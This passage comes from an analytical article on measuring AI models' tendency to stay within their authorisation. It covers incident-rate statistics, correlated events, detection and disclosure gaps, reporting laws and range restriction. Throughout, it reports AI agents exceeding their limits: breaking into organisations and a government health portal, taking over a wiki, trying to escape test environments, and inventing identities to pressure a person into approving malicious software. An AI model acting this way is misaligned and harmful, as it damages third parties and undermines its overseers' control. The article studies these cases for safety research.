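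More recent disclosures don't supply the missing scores, but one again involves Mythos 5. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack. Mythos 5 also went to great lengths in the incident disclosed in July, which involved a different evaluator, so persistence may be a lasting tendency of this model. To judge that, researchers would also need to know how often it gave up in similar situations.

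### Incidents and exposure

A count of incidents depends on much more than a model's disposition:

recorded incidents = opportunities × chance of an attempt × chance of success × chance that someone notices and reports it

A score for respecting limits should mainly predict the chance of an attempt. The other factors can easily outweigh it, as in this invented example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
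| Opportunities | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Attempts | 100 | 20 |
| Successful attempts | 5 | 10 |
| Recorded incidents | 1 | 8 |

Model A is five times as likely to attempt something unauthorised, but Model B is better at hacking and its developer checks more carefully. A researcher who saw only the bottom row of the table would conclude that Model B was less restrained.

Anthropic is unusual in giving a denominator. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six involved in the three incidents, or about 4.3 per 100,000. If the six runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. But Anthropic gives only the total for all its models, so readers cannot calculate separate rates for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

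Even a very large count is hard to interpret without a denominator. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. For illustration, 20,000 cases would be 10% of 200,000 runs but only 0.1% of 20 million.

Mills also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where escape was the only way to complete the task. This rate could be a useful score to compare with later incidents, but because of that setup, it isn't an estimate of how often the model would try to escape in ordinary use.

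A model with no recorded incidents also needs a denominator. Suppose it has completed n independent uses without an incident. If its true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 uses without an incident, a model's true incident rate could still be as high as 30 per 100,000. That is about seven times the 4.3 per 100,000 that Anthropic found for Claude, so the absence of incidents wouldn't show that the model was safer than Claude. A model with Claude's rate would get through 10,000 uses without an incident about 65% of the time.

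The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed any incident. If reviewers catch only half of incidents, the bound doubles to about 6/n. Common faults, such as lying about tools, are easier to study because developers can count them in ordinary conversations.

### Several incidents from one cause

Four of Anthropic's six runs came from a single exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The same set-up exposed that website in all four runs, so they were not independent tests of Opus 4.7's character. Counting the three incidents as independent events, instead of the six runs, gives a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval of about 0.4 to 6.2.

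The Associated Press reports that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into a total of seven organisations during tests run by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. An Irregular spokesperson linked Meta's case to the test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent events as

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

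where m is the number of events in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. If the correlation among these seven break-ins were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 1.75 independent ones. They might reveal a lot about Irregular's procedures and little about differences between the developers' models.

There are also few models to compare, and outsiders can't score some of the most important ones. OpenAI quarantined the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so an independent researcher can't give it a questionnaire or a set of dilemmas now. Only OpenAI could supply a score, ideally one recorded before July.

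### Which incidents become public

Zoos almost always notice when a gorilla dies, but deployment incidents can go undetected. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the intrusions. The Australian government's systems also failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and notified the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. A developer that reviews its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, even if their models behave identically.

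Developers also decide what to disclose. In September, outside researchers described about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki that OpenAI agents had used. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

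Incident counts therefore vary widely. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these were cases OpenAI had reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. If OpenAI reports more of its cases than its competitors do, comparing developers by incident count will make its models look worse than they are.

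Independent investigations can help but may cover too little time. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A test of prediction would need the evidence from May and June.

Researchers can use public databases to find cases, but they would need developers' own records to calculate rates. One such database is a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) has an AI-generated summary and is dated 1 September, although the breaches began in April. The monitor also includes very different kinds of events. Another entry, *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), covers research findings,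 which the monitor classifies as a hazard because no harm had occurred.

### What developers must report by law

Three laws could make the records more consistent, though their authors designed them for oversight rather than for research on traits.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay |
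| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, including loss of control that causes injury or death, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, in a law largely modelled on California's | 72 hours |

These thresholds exclude many events that could help test a trait score. The GPT-4o update probably wouldn't qualify as a critical safety incident in California. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't either, since it caused no known injury and the agent didn't deceive OpenAI. The Hugging Face intrusion is a closer case. SB 53 covers deception that evades a developer's controls only if it demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

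Even a complete set of reports wouldn't be enough to test trait scores. SB 53 requires each report to include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not the number of comparable runs or any earlier test scores. The reports are also exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised and aggregated summaries, but researchers can't match those to the trait scores of particular models. They would need exposure figures from the developers and confidential access to the reports, like the access medical researchers sometimes have to patients' records.

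### Models that never reach the public

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Since the public never used GPT-6.1, there are no incidents from public use to count.

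Withholding the model was sensible, but it makes the tests harder to validate. Suppose a developer scores 20 models for staying within their authorisation and releases only the ten best. The released models will have similar scores, so even an accurate test will do little to predict which of them have more incidents. Psychologists call this *range restriction*. The released Astra models may be an example. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 performed similarly to GPT-6 on most alignment tests, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

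The loss can be calculated if the outcome follows a straight line plus random scatter:

outcome = b × score + scatter

Selecting models by their scores reduces the spread of the scores but leaves b and the scatter unchanged. For any such group, r/√(1 − r²) equals b times the standard deviation of the scores, divided by that of the scatter. If u is the full spread of scores divided by the spread among released models, this ratio is u times as large in the full group. Solving for the full group's correlation gives

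corrected r = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For example, if the correlation among released models is 0.20 and the full spread is twice as large, the corrected correlation is 0.40/√1.12, or about 0.38.

The correction can't make up for a small sample. With 11 released models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.20 runs from about −0.45 to 0.71. Applying the same correction to both ends gives −0.71 to 0.90, so the true relation could be strongly negative, absent or very strongly positive. The formula also assumes that the same linear relation holds among the withheld models. A withheld model that often ignores its limits might cause far more incidents than the line predicts, and those incidents wouldn't appear in the public data.

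Developers may also respond to a bad score by adding safeguards instead of cancelling the release. If they watch a risky model closely and restrict its internet access, it may cause fewer incidents than a model with a better score. The score would then appear useless, or even misleading, because the developer had acted on it, and the formula can't correct for this.

OpenAI could still count GPT-6.1's unauthorised actions in internal use and compare them with those of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 on the same tasks and under the same safeguards. This would restore some of the missing range, although the model's behaviour on internal tasks may not reliably predict how it would have behaved in public use.
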